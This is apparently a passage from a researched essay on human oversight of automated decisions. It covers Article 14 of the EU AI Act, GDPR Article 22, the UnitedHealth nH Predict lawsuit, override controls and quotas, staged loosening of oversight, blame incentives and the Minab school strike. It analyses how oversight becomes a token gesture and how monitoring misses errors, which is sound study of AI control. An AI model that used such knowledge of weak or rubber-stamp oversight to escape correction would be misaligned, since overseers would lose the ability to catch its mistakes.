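An overseer lacks causal power if she has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A benefits officer has only a pseudo-option if she can mark a debt as doubtful, but the software reads her marks once a month and sends the demands every night. Stopping a factory's whole production line is costly, but it is a real option.

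Overseers can also become discouraged if they never see what their corrections do. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them, and updated the assistant with them only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it mattered. A redesigned screen let them pick conversations and share them with one another, which made the task more interesting, but they remained unsure of their effect. A study of eight tutors can't establish how common this is, but the researchers' diagnosis is convincing, because changing the screen can't show overseers the effect of corrections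 that aren't used.

Epistemic access fails when the overseer doesn't know what to look for. A nurse who reviews the scores of the care programme described earlier, without being told that they predict cost, could approve every one of them in good faith. If she sees a high score first, it also draws her attention to facts that agree with it. One remedy is to have her assess the patient before the software shows her the score, though people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first.

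People who lack power can also lack knowledge. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

Self-control can fail because the overseer is exhausted, or because the job is so dull that almost anyone's mind would wander, such as watching a fleet of self-driving cars that hardly ever go wrong. Checking everything at speed isn't much better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

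A power to override can fail because the overseer has the wrong intentions. The clearest example is a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the model whenever it ranks a Black applicant highly, but conflicting duties are probably a more common cause. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must guard against unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her duty to invite the best discourages her from correcting it.

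Small weaknesses in each condition compound. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong recommendations. The software lets the overseer change 90 of them, and she would recognise 60% of those as wrong, which is 54. She is alert for two-thirds of these, or 36, and makes the effort to override three-quarters of those, or 27. The other 73 mistakes get through, even though none of these figures looks disastrous alone. Training that raised her recognition rate to 80% would increase the number she corrects only to 36.

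### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds some measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the overseer to:

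- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties apply from December 2027.

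Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well. It covers self-control and intentions much less, apart from its reference to automation bias. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring deployers to ensure that the overseer has training, authority and support. But an employer could meet the provider's specifications and still give the overseer 400 cases a day. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a regulator will have to decide what "effectively" means for each kind of system.

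Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted in 2018, a decision falls outside this restriction only if human involvement is "meaningful", not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

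Courts have examined whether claimed human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers suspected of fraud. The ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores similarly suggests that an employee's involvement may not make a lender's decision a human one if the employee draws strongly on the score.

The two laws can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same office. If reviewers could easily override a model but have agreed with it 10,000 times in a row, the design may satisfy Article 14. Under Article 22, the same record would raise the suspicion that nobody is really deciding, though a very accurate model might also explain it. Article 22 also gives companies an awkward incentive to employ a genuine reviewer whether or not she improves anything, because its restrictions don't apply to the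 decisions she reviews.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American criminal risk scores and Allegheny County's child-protection tool. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for certain high-impact decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them.

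Green argues that these policies make a flawed model look acceptable because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes, even though most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The agency can then use the model, the vendor can sell it, and a junior employee can be blamed for an error.

He would instead require the agency to first justify in writing why a model suits the decision at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the model improves people's decisions. The agency shouldn't use a model that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with an overseer. It would then publish its justification and could not start using the model until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

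But removing the person may be worse. In Allegheny County, hotline workers resisted many of the wrong scores that a software fault produced, and an automatic rule would have acted on all of them. Green agrees that governments shouldn't hand these decisions to machines. The disagreement is partly about what to compare a model under human oversight with.

Suppose an agency's old procedure makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a new model would make 130. Nobody would adopt the model by itself. The agency adds a reviewer, who brings the total down to 110, and because of this it adopts the model. Green and the reviewer's defenders could both accept these numbers. The defenders are right that she helps, since removing her would add 20 mistakes. Green's complaint is that, because of her, the agency replaced a procedure that made 100 mistakes with one that makes 110.

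The first step of the argument now looks too sweeping. In the later Colorado trial, social workers who saw a risk score made better decisions, which is good evidence that people can sometimes add a great deal to a model. But results differ so much between settings that the case for his demand, evidence about the particular form of oversight, is if anything stronger.

Democratic approval is a less certain safeguard. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a submission that left out the legal problem, and the public might have approved it too if they had voted on the same document. Approval protects people only if those who give it see honest evidence, including the evidence against the model. Green's proposal is also designed for governments. A private employer has no electorate, so a regulator, or a works council that represents its staff, would have to give approval instead.

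### Whether UnitedHealth's staff could disagree with nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota may show how courts treat cases where staff could disagree with a model but allegedly had reason not to. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and others sued the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in November 2023, alleging that the company used a model called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

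The model compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. The newsletter reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the model, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

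If staff had to meet that target for each patient, they would have less than five hours' leeway on a predicted stay of 20 days. Averaging over many patients would give them more leeway, but not much. For 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days, 1% of the total is ten days, so a single patient who needed 14 extra days would exceed the allowance. An employee working under this target may have the authority to approve a longer stay but still expect to be penalized for using it.

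The case is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint says that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversal rate is a reason to worry about the other 9,980 denials, but it can't be applied to them directly because patients who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't.

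UnitedHealth calls the central allegation, that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a "faulty premise", according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026). Judge John Tunheim had already dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with it. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the question is whether the company followed that policy.

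In the March order, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled that the plaintiffs may see documents about the model's goals and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code. She also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for such claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but a stricter policy unrelated to the model could also have caused it.

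The personnel records should be better evidence of authority than an organisation chart. If doctors often approved stays well beyond the prediction without being penalised, the company's answer is credible. If those who did so got poor reviews, a doctor's signature on each denial would mean much less.

No court has yet decided which is true. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. UnitedHealth has asked to add a defence based on the rates that companies file with regulators. In August, the plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier.

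### Ways to control overrides

An organisation that gives staff a real power to override will also want to guard against its misuse. The common methods of preventing misuse have different weaknesses.

| Method | What it offers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | Managers can find patterns | Agreeing with the model becomes the easy option |
| Second review | A colleague can catch one person's mistake or prejudice | Delay, or a colleague who approves everything |
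| Referral of uncertain cases | People spend their time where the model is unsure | Nobody sees the model's confident mistakes |
| Tracked results | The organisation learns whether overrides help | Outcomes are missing, or measure the wrong goal |
| A limit on numbers | Staff save overrides for strong cases | Staff who reach the limit must accept a known mistake |

In California, the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* requires a supervisor to approve any change to an offender's risk level. The supervisor then chooses a label from a list, such as "Override High to Low", and writes down the supporting factors. The labels make it easy to count how often officers move people up or down. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* describes a different approach, a federal policy that lets probation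 officers override a risk class only for listed reasons, such as persistent violence or mental illness.

Requiring paperwork only for overrides pushes staff towards following the model. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report may let a bad output stand because she can't think of a good explanation for changing it. An organisation could reduce this effect by also asking staff for their reasons in a random sample of cases where they followed the model. It could also require a second opinion based on the harm at stake, so that jailing someone needs two signatures whether or not the model recommends it.

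Referral differs in that the model helps choose which cases a person decides. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called *conformal prediction*, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The decision is automatic if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses among the answers if it has several. For some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

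Suppose the model decides 700 of 1,000 cases by itself and refers 300 to people. If its prediction sets include the right answer 95% of the time, about 50 sets will lack it. If 30 of those are among the 700, no overseer will see them. A decisive fact that isn't in the data, such as a broken leg, won't lower the model's confidence. Staff and the people affected therefore need a way to request human review of a case that the model would decide by itself.

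### Override rates at banks

Bank supervisors used to give the clearest official advice on tracking overrides. American regulators issued model guidance known as SR 11-7 in 2011, and the deposit insurer adopted it in 2017. The insurer's version, FDIC (2024), treats any override as a sign that the model has limitations or in some respect isn't working as intended. It tells banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track the results. It adds that a model often needs revising if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve on it. SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), a Saudi central bank rule that no longer applies, also told banks to identify who may approve overrides and to track the performance of overrides separately.

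Overrides that work can show where a model needs correcting. If a bank's loan officers keep accepting self-employed applicants whom the model refuses, and those applicants repay, the bank should correct the model so that applicants don't depend on finding a sympathetic officer. The override rate alone shows little, so the bank also has to measure how accurate the overrides are.

American regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened and listening to the people who use it, but it has no passage on overrides and so no longer tells banks to track them. Banks can still do so, and have good commercial reasons to. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.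 The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and says that regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### A budget of overrides

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. In the model, two homeless households arrive in each period and compete for one place in transitional housing, which offers more support than a shelter. The official rule gives the place to the household in greater need. The caseworker may give it to the other household if that one would benefit more, but only a fixed number of times.

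Let V(τ, k) be the most total welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. She should override when the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

Suppose she can override once in two weeks, and in each week there is a 50% chance that overriding would gain nothing. Otherwise the gain is 5 or 7, with equal probability. An override saved for the second week is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 7 = 3 on average, so she should use it in the first week if there is any gain. Now suppose the possible gains are 2 and 10. The saved override is still worth 3, but she should pass up a gain of 2 in the first week and wait.

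If every gain were 100 times as large, the threshold would be too, and she would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides, under a common assumption about how the benefits of housing are distributed. How often a sensible caseworker overrides depends on whether the gains are similar or include a few very large ones. Two offices with equally good staff could therefore have different override rates, which is another reason not to judge staff by the rate.

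The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there used their own judgement instead of a scoring tool, so the researchers inferred the usual rule by training a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household. They counted any decision that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

Caseworkers responded to how many places were free. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that staff sent someone to a shelter against the usual rule were 19% lower. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. That might mean staff use their overrides early, as the model predicts when gains are similar, but households who waited over the weekend may have had unusual problems. The data show that scarcity affects how staff use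 their discretion, but not whether a limit would improve it, because they include no quota on overrides and no measure of how much anyone gained.

A fixed limit on overrides seems hard to defend where the decision is serious. A caseworker who used her last override on Thursday would have to follow the rule on Friday, even for a family in immediate danger. The model's overrides also replace the official goal of helping those in greatest need with the goal of doing the most good, and the agency should choose between these goals openly. Requiring a conversation with a supervisor after a set number of overrides would keep most of the benefit of a limit and avoid the worst of the harm.

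### Loosening oversight in stages

Oversight can also loosen as evidence builds up. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

The plan limits the harm from early mistakes, and acne creams are a sensible place to start. But reaching the 100th patient proves nothing unless the doctor was checking the AI's recommendations. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues observe that a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight. One test would be to mix in 20 invented patients who should not get the recommended cream, perhaps because they are allergic to it. If the doctor approves the cream for five of them, her approvals for real patients are weak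 evidence. She could also write her own prescription for some patients before seeing the AI's.

If the doctor carefully checks 100 patients and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a group with only ten patients among the 100, such as people with very dark skin, it could be as high as 26%. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on the consequences of the mistakes and how often doctors make them too.

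The second stage removes the doctor's power to stop a prescription before the patient gets it. Before allowing that, the state should know that the likely mistakes are reversible and that the doctor can reach patients quickly. It should also have followed up the first 100 patients. Acne treatments can take weeks to work, so if patients sign up fast, the 101st may arrive before anyone knows how the earlier patients did. A minimum waiting time would solve this.

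By the third stage, 500 patients without a serious mistake would put the upper limit at about 0.6%. The weekly sample that follows has to be large enough to detect any change for the worse. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and makes two serious mistakes. A doctor who checks 20 patients at random has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them, and about a 57% chance over four such weeks. Checking more of the unusual cases would help, as would an easy way for patients to report problems. If the company changes the AI or adds medicines to the list, the earlier results no longer describe the system in use, and a doctor should go back to approving each prescription in advance.

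## Who answers for overriding and for failing to override

A doctor who checks an AI system's prescriptions can make two mistakes. She can reject a prescription that would have helped the patient, or approve one that does harm. Counting the times she gets it right, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The model was right | The model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides it | Wrong override: she adds a mistake | Right override: she prevents a mistake, often without anyone noticing |
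| She accepts it | Right acceptance: the case goes as it should | Wrong acceptance: she lets a mistake through |

An employee may be blamed more for wrongly overriding a model than for wrongly accepting its answer, even when the two mistakes do equal harm. If she overrides a correct answer, the file names her as the person who rejected it, but if she accepts a wrong one, she can say that she followed the system her employer gave her.

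### How unequal blame distorts the choice

Let q be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the model is wrong in the case before her. Let L_o be the penalty she faces for a wrong override and L_f the penalty for a wrong acceptance (f for "failing to override"). A penalty might be a lawsuit, a reprimand or bad press.

The algebra is the same as for the detention threshold, with the overseer's own penalties in place of the harm to other people. An overseer who wants only to protect herself therefore overrides when

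q > L_o / (L_o + L_f)

With penalties of 4 and 1, she overrides only if she is more than 80% sure that the model is wrong. But if the two mistakes do equal harm, she should override whenever she is more than 50% sure.

Suppose she has 100 cases in which she correctly estimates a 70% chance that the model is wrong. Overriding them all would produce 30 mistakes and a penalty of 30 × 4 = 120. Accepting them all would produce 70 mistakes but a penalty of only 70, so she accepts them, and 40 more people get the wrong decision than if she had overridden the model.

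This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a manager gives the same reprimand for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, but audits mainly the overrides, and so discovers 80% of wrong overrides and only 20% of wrong acceptances. The expected penalty for a wrong override is then four times that for a wrong acceptance.

The imbalance can also be reversed. After a scandal in which staff approved a model's bad decisions, the penalty might be 1 for a wrong override and 4 for a wrong approval. Staff would then override whenever they saw more than a 20% chance that the model was wrong, so they would reject many answers they thought were probably right. In bail courts, the direction of the override matters as well. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice risks a lot, because that person may commit a crime that makes the news. Jailing someone against its advice carries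 almost no risk for her, because she will probably never find out if the person was harmless.

Most overseers also care about the people affected by their decisions, which reduces the distortion. If the doctor adds 5 to each penalty for the harm to the patient, the totals are 9 and 6, and the bar drops from 80% to 60%. Rewarding correct overrides would help too. With the original penalties of 4 and 1, a reward of 3 for each correct override would lower the bar to 4/(4 + 1 + 3), or 50%. But an employer can only reward correct overrides if it finds out which ones were correct, and as the bail studies showed, that can be very difficult.

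It is simpler to judge the overseer by what she knew at the time. If she overrides whenever she has good reason to put the chance that the model is wrong at 70%, about three in ten of her overrides will be mistaken. An employer that treats these as failures is punishing her for decisions that were reasonable when she made them.

### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with an AI

The best evidence on how people assign blame comes from medicine. In a 2025 randomised study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues had laypeople play jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Jurors considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality, according to Garris (2025) in *Fault Lines*, written for the medical school at Brown University, where the study was based. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, according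 to the podcast Code & Cure.

A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has made a wrong override, and one who agrees with an AI's mistaken all-clear has made a wrong acceptance. The patient is equally badly off in both cases, but the jurors blamed the first radiologist more. They still blamed the second, so penalties of 4 and 1 probably exaggerate the difference. If jurors found against the first radiologist 75% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the bar for overriding would be 0.75/(0.75 + 0.50), or 60%.

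Cheng and Shroff (2025) explain in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that jurors were more lenient when they had data on the AI's precision. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and ten of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist who treated every flag as true would misdiagnose 90 people. But a jury sees only the patient whose bleed a radiologist missed, and unless jurors know the other figures, the flag looks like a warning that no competent doctor would ignore.

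Researchers at Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall published a follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In its imaginary case, an AI correctly marked a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). Doctors had given the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice than when she had read it once. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, had 282 participants.

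The radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage whether she read the scan once or twice, so jurors seem to have given her credit for visibly taking care. That is reasonable if a second reading catches more bleeds. But giving such credit also gives hospitals a reason to add a hurried second reading that protects them in court without helping patients.

An experiment on treatment decisions suggests something similar. Lawyers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or nonstandard care. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports the conclusion that doctors who follow advice to depart from standard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Relias Media's *Artificial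 Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* advises doctors to follow an AI's recommendation unless they feel strongly that it is wrong.

This amounts to advising doctors to override the AI only when they think it is well over 50% likely to be wrong. That may protect the doctor, but when she thinks the AI is 60% likely to be wrong, her patient would usually do better if she overrode it.

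In real trials, unlike these experiments, jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The legal question is whether a competent doctor would have acted as the defendant did, which doesn't depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors act on what they expect juries to do, so even an exaggerated fear of blame can change the care patients receive.

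### Public judgements about bail

In the bail surveys by Lima and colleagues, each respondent read eight cases that differed in whether the defendant got bail and whether he reoffended. Respondents assigned more causal responsibility and blame for decisions to grant bail than for decisions to deny it. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to deny bail, whatever the tool recommends.

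Respondents most wanted a justification of the decision, from people and AI alike. Blame and liability came last. They also praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones.

In the survey about advice, the judge always did what the adviser recommended. The results therefore show how the public evaluates advisers, but not how it would view someone who rejected good advice or followed bad advice. The sample was also young, and almost 60% were liberal, compared with about a third of Americans.

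### Overseers with six options and with one

How responsible people feel also depends on how much choice the software appears to give them. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds after an alarm, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

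An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was among those left. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about who was responsible.

Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the other three groups did. They had also decided faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising because the only working button was the correct one. Having two options instead of six did not significantly affect accuracy or how responsible people felt.

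Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not differ either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

The people with one option seem to have judged their position correctly, because they had almost no influence over the drone. The other three groups are more worrying. Someone with six buttons appeared to have more choice and felt more responsible, but was just as helpless as someone with one, because no action could have prevented the last crash. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers several buttons that don't help, and they might blame themselves when something went wrong.

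The drone was simulated, and the participants were not trained overseers. The questionnaire had no questions about the company that would have deployed the drone, so participants could not blame it for giving them seven seconds.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared an operator who takes the blame for an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, whom she called a *moral crumple zone*, protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is usually the last person to have touched the controls, and so the easiest to find.

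In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and named this as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

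Vasquez would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road, so she deserves some of the blame. But Uber designed a job in which people predictably stop watching. She alone faced criminal punishment, which fits Elish's description well.

A stronger claim is that an overseer who lacks the time, information or authority to correct a model should bear no blame for its mistakes, because people are to blame only for what they could have known about and prevented.

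A benefits officer who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. One could argue that by accepting the role, she took on a duty to refuse work she can't do properly. If she signs a statement that she has reviewed every file, she is to blame for giving a false assurance, which her employer uses to keep the system running. But she isn't necessarily to blame for each wrong decision in the way that someone who noticed the error and ignored it would be.

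How strong a person's duty to refuse is depends on what she knows and what she would lose by refusing. A nurse who was never told that a model's scores predict cost can't refuse to use them for that reason. A senior surgeon can and should refuse to operate without the patient's notes. A clerk on a temporary contract who refuses may lose her job to someone less scrupulous. She still has a duty to report the problem, but most of the blame belongs to whoever set the caseload.

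Refusal also has to have a safe outcome. In the drone experiment, participants could reject every option but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. If the benefits officer's refusal leaves a family with no money, she has no good choice. Her employer could give her one by letting payments continue while someone reviews the file.

### The school in Minab

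On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports put the number of dead between 156 and 175, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's walls, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

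American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines satellite pictures with other intelligence and recommends targets. It used Anthropic's Claude, among other AI tools.

Press accounts of what went wrong differ in emphasis. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials blamed the people who compile target lists for missing changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt it.

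Later reports drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon's own investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* adds that military staff apparently expected Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence. According to Bloomberg's sources in Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, the size of the assault also left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut its resources for protecting civilians.

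Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Louis Mosley, its head for the UK and Europe, said of the war in general that "responsibility always remains with the military organization" (International Business Times, *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'*). In October its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Bloomberg's report was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, but advised people to wait for the final investigation. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* also reports him saying that Palantir had since built extra AI checks, and that one person could now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks.

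That is a cut from about 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar meant it as praise, and said that AI makes safety checks more consistent. But if people spent some of those hours noticing when something looked odd, users of the faster system would need another way to notice it.

In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Sankar also offered a general rule for liability. A car's maker answers for defects, and its owner answers for driving it into a neighbour's house. Minab may not fit either half of the rule. If staff relied on Maven for a check it didn't perform, they misused it, but Palantir may have been able to foresee that mistake and warn them. It is not publicly known whether Palantir did warn them.

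Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, because the company can't see exactly how the military uses its models. He said the principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and that he thinks it "was obeyed here" (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He may be right, but without knowing how the model was used, he can't know how much information the human had. A person who approves a target from an outdated record meets the principle but can't catch the mistake.

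In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). So the public doesn't know whether an AI tool proposed or ranked the school as a target, whether anyone looked at a recent picture of it, how long the last review took, or whether the reviewer could have removed it from the list without trouble.

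These facts would change who is to blame. An officer who never received the 2019 warning did not ignore it, although press reports cited by O'Connor refer to "ignored warnings". If the reviewer had a current picture and an hour to study it, much of the blame is the reviewer's. If the reviewer had a few seconds and a record marked "military", the blame belongs mainly to those who set the pace, cut the civilian protection staff and left the two databases unconnected. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for such reviews is "exceedingly small", though he was describing these systems in general.

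Blaming "human error" does little to settle who is responsible, since all these explanations involve one. When the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, the ship had no AI on board, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the same error. He also says militaries rarely get tools that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Not asking for them is a choice about the system's objective, which no reviewer on the night could have corrected.

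### Who should pay

Deciding who deserves blame does not settle who should pay compensation. Suppose a fault in a hospital's scan-reading model injures one patient every ten years, at a cost of $1 million each time, or $100,000 a year on average. The vendor could prevent these injuries with a software check for $20,000 a year, or the hospital could do so with a second reader for $150,000 a year. The radiologist has the final say but is already reading as many scans as she can.

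| Rule | Who pays here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The radiologist, if control means the final say; the hospital or vendor, if it means real power over the system | "Control" can mean either |
| Cheapest prevention | The vendor | A court has to estimate what each precaution would have cost |
| Joint liability | Any of those legally at fault, for the whole loss; they then settle the shares among themselves | A rich defendant may pay for a bankrupt one's fault |
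| Employer's liability | The hospital, if the radiologist was negligent | It may not cover contractors, and doesn't by itself reach the vendor |

If whoever has the final say is liable, the radiologist pays for something she couldn't prevent, which makes her a moral crumple zone, and the fault remains. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Here that is the vendor, which would spend $20,000 to save $100,000. If the hospital alone had to pay, it would not hire the second reader, because she costs more than the injuries. A large hospital might instead pay the vendor to add the check, but a small one might not know that the check was possible.

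Joint liability is best for the patient, who can collect the full amount without first proving how the fault was divided. Under a rule like Colorado's, each company normally pays only its own share, so the patient may not recover the full amount if one of them can't pay.

Employer's liability suits overseers particularly well because most of them can't afford to compensate anyone and don't have the power to change the system. A sensible combination would let the patient collect from the hospital or the vendor, which would then divide the cost according to who could have prevented the injury more cheaply. Overseers would personally pay or face punishment only if they were reckless or dishonest, for example if they signed for files they had never opened.

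None of this would help the families in Minab much. The main American law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

Where compensation is available, making the employer pay instead of the overseer doesn't automatically correct her incentives, because the employer still decides whom to discipline. A hospital that pays for both kinds of mistake has good reason to penalise each mistake in proportion to the harm it does. But if juries award more when a doctor has rejected a correct warning, as the mock trials suggest they might, the hospital's lawyers will tell its doctors to follow the AI.
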